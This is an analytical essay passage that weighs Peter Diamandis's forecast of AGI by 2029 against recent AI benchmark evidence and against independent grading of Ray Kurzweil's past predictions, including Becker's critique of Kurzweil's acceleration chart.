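Diamandis told Keating that the cost of running AI had fallen by 99.9 percent in a year, a thousandfold drop. In the next sentence he put the fall at 99 percent and heading towards 99.99, which is between a hundredfold and a ten-thousandfold drop. He didn't say which models or tasks he meant. Whatever the true figure, lower costs mainly make AI's existing abilities more widely available, so they are weak evidence of when it will gain the abilities it still needs for AGI.

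### Fermat's Last Theorem

Diamandis's optimism has held up best in mathematics. In their 2026 interview, transcribed by Castmagic, Diamandis asked Keating whether he believed that the best models were solving mathematics no human had solved. Keating replied that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had told him that models were very good at checking proofs. But Tao had also said that nobody had used one to generate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Keating said that models "can't even reproduce" what Wiles did.

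Diamandis replied that this wasn't his field and cited Wissner-Gross, who thinks that "math is cooked". Diamandis said the models were far outperforming most people with doctorates in mathematics, though "maybe not yet" the very best.

Tao's answer applied to the models of the time. In any case, Diamandis had asked about mathematics that no human had solved, and Wiles's proof was a poor test of that. Wiles solved this problem some thirty years ago, so a model that reproduced his proof could draw on decades of human work.

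Better evidence on new mathematics came from OpenAI's Astra model, and the answer to the question Diamandis put to Keating is now yes. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington in August on Astra's results, which included solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

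It is less clear that the other sciences will follow within five years, as he expects. A computer can check a proof in full, so a model can try thousands of approaches and get immediate feedback on each. His recipe of benchmarks and rapid iteration therefore suits mathematics well. But a biologist may have to wait months for an experiment, and the result may be ambiguous. Hassabis's relativity test is also hard because nobody gave Einstein a statement to prove, and he had to work out which assumption about space and time was wrong.

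### How much of a job can AI do?

The most direct evidence about AGI comes from giving AI the work that people are paid to do. METR's software tasks come fairly close to this. The Mythos preview roughly doubled the best result on them, from the 1.5 hours that the Forecasting Research Institute gives for April 2026 to about three hours. The median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so both groups' dates may again prove too late.

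Diamandis's argument depends on this kind of progress, and a jump of that size is better evidence for AGI by 2029 than anything about release dates. But the tasks are still only parts of a job. In August, Axios noted that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

The panel's own forecasts suggest that AGI may come long after AI can do such tasks. The median expert expected AI to do a day's software work by 2030 but put AGI twenty years later. To count as AGI, AI would have to outdo strong professionals in every desk job at an affordable price.

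That gap could close much faster if AI takes over AI research, since it could then work on its own remaining weaknesses. Anthropic expects Claude to automate nearly all AI research and engineering soon, according to the same Axios article. Hassabis was more cautious in May, when he told Axios that the field had reached only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. If people are still choosing the goals and checking the results in 2028, 2029 is probably too early for AGI.

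## How far does Kurzweil's record justify Diamandis's trust?

In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, Diamandis argues that readers should believe Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029 because of his record. He says Kurzweil's earlier predictions were 86 percent accurate and that Kurzweil got the timing right as well as the direction.

The first step relies on Kurzweil's own grading of his predictions, and outside graders put his accuracy at half his figure or less. The claim about timing is also weak. The last step, from his old predictions to his prediction about AGI, is harder to judge, and Kurzweil does better on it than some of his critics allow.

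### Where the 86 percent comes from

The 147 predictions behind the figure all come from one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and concern one year, 2009, though Diamandis describes them as made "since the 1990s". Kurzweil (2010) marked them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make 127, or 86 percent of the total. Without the "essentially correct" group, his score would be 78 percent.

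"Essentially correct" meant that a prediction would come true a year or two late. Kurzweil argued that a short delay shouldn't count against him because he had made his predictions by decade. That's reasonable, but when he published the report in October 2010, he said only that these twelve were "likely to come true", so he was partly giving himself credit for new forecasts.

Kurzweil would apply the same leniency to AI. In a film he made, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Mitch Kapor would win their bet in that case, but Kurzweil says his own vision would still have been essentially correct. So anyone who cites the 86 percent in support of 2029 should probably take that date to mean 2029 or a few years later.

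The score also depends on how one divides the book into predictions. In January 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and gave himself credit for 102, or 94 percent, as John Rennie recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October he had found 39 more, and the number he considered only partially correct had risen from 3 to 17.

Some of the marks Kurzweil gave his own predictions are generous. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he marked this correct by counting cameras and MP3 players as portable computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he included the printer on the desk, and he added that chips with several cores would soon put several computers in each device.

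Other predictions deserved the marks they received. Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would mainly use portable computers, and in the third quarter of 2008 laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million.

### What outside graders found

The most careful check is Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Armstrong, who researches AI forecasts, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 percent as true or weakly true and 46 percent as false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A second group, recruited through a site that rewards volunteers with points, was harsher, rating 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

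In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which came from the same 1999 book. 34 volunteers rated 105 statements. About 24 percent of their ratings were true or weakly true and 65 percent were false or weakly false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements. They called all five false, and each concerned virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance.

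Alex Knapp reviewed twelve of the 2009 predictions for Forbes in March 2012 and found most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis. One of the twelve was that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion. Knapp called it "wrong in every way", because the dot-com bubble burst soon after Kurzweil made the prediction and a decade of stagnation followed.

In his reply, which appears in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), Kurzweil accused Knapp of judging the field by his own limited observations. In his 2010 report he had already complained that critics picked out his failures and ignored the rest. He has a point, because twelve predictions chosen by a critic can't give a success rate for all 147. The New Atlantis was also a little unfair to fault him for citing the 2010 report without mentioning that he wrote it, since he calls it "my report" later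 in the same reply.

The lowest score comes from *futurist predictions* (2022) by the programmer Dan Luu. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had once cited, using the version online at the time, and found 7 percent of the predictions accurate.

| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
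| The second volunteer group | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given |

Armstrong's numbers deserve the most weight because he used many graders and tried to cover every prediction. His volunteers may not have known about every product on sale in 2009, which would have lowered Kurzweil's score, but that can't explain a 44-point gap.

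None of these percentages reflects how hard the predictions were. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, a score of 50 percent, although only the first required foresight. Many of the successes also overlap. Kurzweil gets three marks for predicting that computers would connect wirelessly, cables would start to disappear and people would download their music, though all three largely follow from the spread of wireless networks.

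On the other hand, a score of 42 percent is better than it sounds, because a specific claim about life ten years ahead can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right. Luu also gave other professional futurists scores similar to the one he gave Kurzweil, with 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 percent for Patrick Dixon.

### One prediction, three marks

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would still use keyboards but would create most text by dictating to a computer, and that speech recognition would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists. He marked this prediction partially correct. Knapp said it was "not even close". Armstrong called it false when he graded a small random sample of the predictions himself, before recruiting volunteers.

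Kurzweil defended the prediction by pointing out that a dictation app had become one of the most popular free iPhone apps in December 2009, and he told Knapp that people were dictating text messages all the time. But he had predicted that most text would be dictated, and he admitted in his own report that it wasn't. The statement about keyboards was true but hardly a prediction. The prediction was therefore wrong as written, though Kurzweil had correctly seen where the technology was going.

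For several of his disputed marks, Kurzweil had predicted that something would be common or dominant, but when the year came he showed only that it existed. IEEE Spectrum cites three-dimensional chips, which Kurzweil said were in common use in 2009. A 2008 market survey had expected them to reach only about 6 percent of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015.

### Was he right about when?

Diamandis includes self-driving cars among the things Kurzweil "got right", but that prediction is one of only three, out of 147, that Kurzweil admitted getting wrong. He told Knapp that Google's cars had driven more than 200,000 miles by 2012, but that the technology was still experimental.

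Diamandis's best example is chess. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998 (Diamandis says by 2000), and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. The prediction was clear, dated and about AI, but it isn't one of the 147 predictions, and neither is Diamandis's example of the fall of the Soviet Union.

Kurzweil predicted in the same 1980s book that portable computers would connect to worldwide libraries and databases. That came true too, but Rennie points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

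Kurzweil has also been too optimistic about computing power, his specialty. He expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations per second, by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine was still almost eight times slower, and he was counting on an IBM machine due to begin operating in 2012. Because computing power grows exponentially, an eightfold shortfall meant a delay of only about three years. A similar delay for AGI would move it to 2032, which most people would still consider a remarkable forecast.

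Kurzweil's dates for medicine have slipped much further. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he had moved this to 2029, 18 years later than his original date. Luu also found that Kurzweil had overstated how fast life expectancy was already rising, putting it at almost half a year annually when the true rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Diamandis repeats the longevity forecast in his newsletter alongside the one for AGI, without indicating that he trusts it any less.

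One popular defence of Kurzweil is that he is right about what will happen but about ten years early, since many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. Another possibility is that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Applied to a forecast made in 1999 for 2029, the first rule would put AGI in 2039 and the second in 2059. Neither rule should be applied mechanically, because chess came early and speech recognition late. But the record does show that Kurzweil's dates are not reliable to within a year or two. His date for AGI has an advantage over his date for longevity because he has never had to move it.

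### From gadgets to AGI

Most of the 147 predictions concern devices and how people would use them. In 1999 engineers knew roughly how to make a lighter laptop, but nobody knew how to build an AGI. Kurzweil was relying on brain scans to provide the design. In 2005 he described the resolution of non-invasive scanners as doubling every year, which would have improved it roughly 500,000-fold by 2024. Adam Becker, a physicist turned journalist, writes in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, that resolution in 2024 was not appreciably better than in 2000.

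AI advanced anyway, because companies trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, which took computing power far more than brain scans. So Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from, but right that cheap computing would matter enormously. He had also predicted in 1999 that by 2019 most computing would go to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, programs that improve by imitating evolution. Genetic algorithms never took over, but predicting the rise of neural networks in 1999 was impressive. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil's software predictions were generally much better than his predictions about hardware and biology. If so, he is better at predicting AI than his overall scores suggest.

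Sceptics have made bad predictions about AI too. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's latest book for The American Scholar, Sam Kean recalls that in 2014 the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio predicted computers would need at least twenty more years to interpret images on their own. Google released a program that did so a month later. Kean still doubts that Kurzweil's success with computing will carry over to farming or medicine, since crops take time to grow and researchers have to test drugs on living creatures. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's promises about disease and ageing, but AGI itself doesn't depend on growing crops or testing drugs.

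### Becker's objection to the chart

Kurzweil argues that progress has always accelerated, using a chart of milestones from the first life on Earth to the computer. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of exponential progress. Becker replies that the chart only counts down to the present.

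A made-up example shows why. Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps between them are 900 million years, then 90 million, and finally 90 years. Every gap is nine-tenths of the time between the earlier event and today, so the points form a straight line no matter what the events were. The line also implies that change becomes infinitely fast today, but the same method used in 1900 would have implied that it became infinitely fast in 1900.

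Becker thinks people naturally choose events this way because they remember the recent past in much more detail. He notes that Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, and that its biological milestones mostly lead towards humans, as if humans were the goal of evolution. Kurzweil found the same pattern in lists from fifteen other sources, but the people who wrote those lists were also looking back from the present, so the lists don't remove the problem.

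Becker is right about the chart, but the 2029 date depends on a different curve, the one for computing power per dollar, which uses the prices and speeds of real machines. A computer from 1965 has the same position on that curve whether someone draws the curve in 1970 or 2026.

Becker has separate objections to that curve. He argues that exponential growth always ends and that transistors are approaching the size of atoms. He also cites economists who found that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. These are serious problems for a forecast about 2045, which would require another twelve doublings after 2029. They are less serious for the 2029 forecast, because only about three years remain and, at one doubling every sixteen months, Kurzweil's curve requires less than a fivefold gain in that time.

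More computing power may not bring a proportional gain in intelligence, either. Becker cites a 2022 study in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in weather forecasting, protein folding, chess and Go. That counts against a sudden explosion of intelligence. But if computing power keeps doubling on schedule, and each doubling adds a fixed amount of ability, ability still rises steadily and could reach the human level.

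The strongest reason to take 2029 seriously comes from today's AI systems. What they can and can't do is much better evidence about the next three years than whether Kurzweil was right that people would wear computers in their earrings in 2009. When he made his AGI forecast in 1999, almost nobody could check it against working technology, so his reputation was one of the few things to go on. Now anyone can examine what AI systems do, and many forecasters give AGI by 2029 a substantial chance.

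### Diamandis's answer to Becker

Brian Keating raised Becker's book in the interview that Castmagic transcribed. Diamandis replied, "Oh my God, what a loser." He then pointed to falling child mortality, a doubling of life expectancy and rising literacy, and said an appendix to his own book had about a hundred charts of such gains. He argued that technology was the only force that could lift up all of humanity.

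In fairness to Diamandis, Keating had summarised Becker's broader case that Silicon Valley's leaders are pursuing a utopia that will end in dystopia, but hadn't mentioned the milestone chart. Diamandis had to ask for Becker's name, so he may not have known the argument in detail.

His answer is relevant to the broader case, because technology has helped to make people healthier and richer. But it doesn't show that today's AI companies will use their power well. It also doesn't address Becker's objection to the chart, because a fall in child mortality isn't evidence of whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2059.

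### What Diamandis stands to gain

The newsletter that praises Kurzweil's accuracy also advertises Diamandis's book *We Are As Gods*. If each of the 100 places at the MIT event had gone to someone who bought 100 copies, Diamandis would have sold 10,000 books. He said openly that he wanted to make the *New York Times* bestseller list. He also said the book needed to reach as many people as possible "before AGI arrives and changes everything", a pitch that is more urgent if AGI is expected soon.

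Kurzweil's reputation has long helped Diamandis's businesses. In 2010 Singularity University charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and $25,000 for a ten-week programme, and Rennie observed that the whole enterprise rested on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision. Diamandis has also co-founded a fund that invests in AI.

Diamandis's financial interests don't make the forecast wrong, and he may well have invested in AI because he believed Kurzweil. But they give him a reason to choose favorable evidence, and he did so in the newsletter. He repeated Kurzweil's own score, left out the much lower independent ones and counted a failed prediction as a success.

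His investments are also weaker evidence of conviction than they seem, because an AI fund can profit from several years of excitement about AGI even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2045. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is a better sign of sincerity, since it depends only on whether a machine passes their test by 2029. But the stake is only $20,000 plus interest, and the money goes to charity whoever wins.
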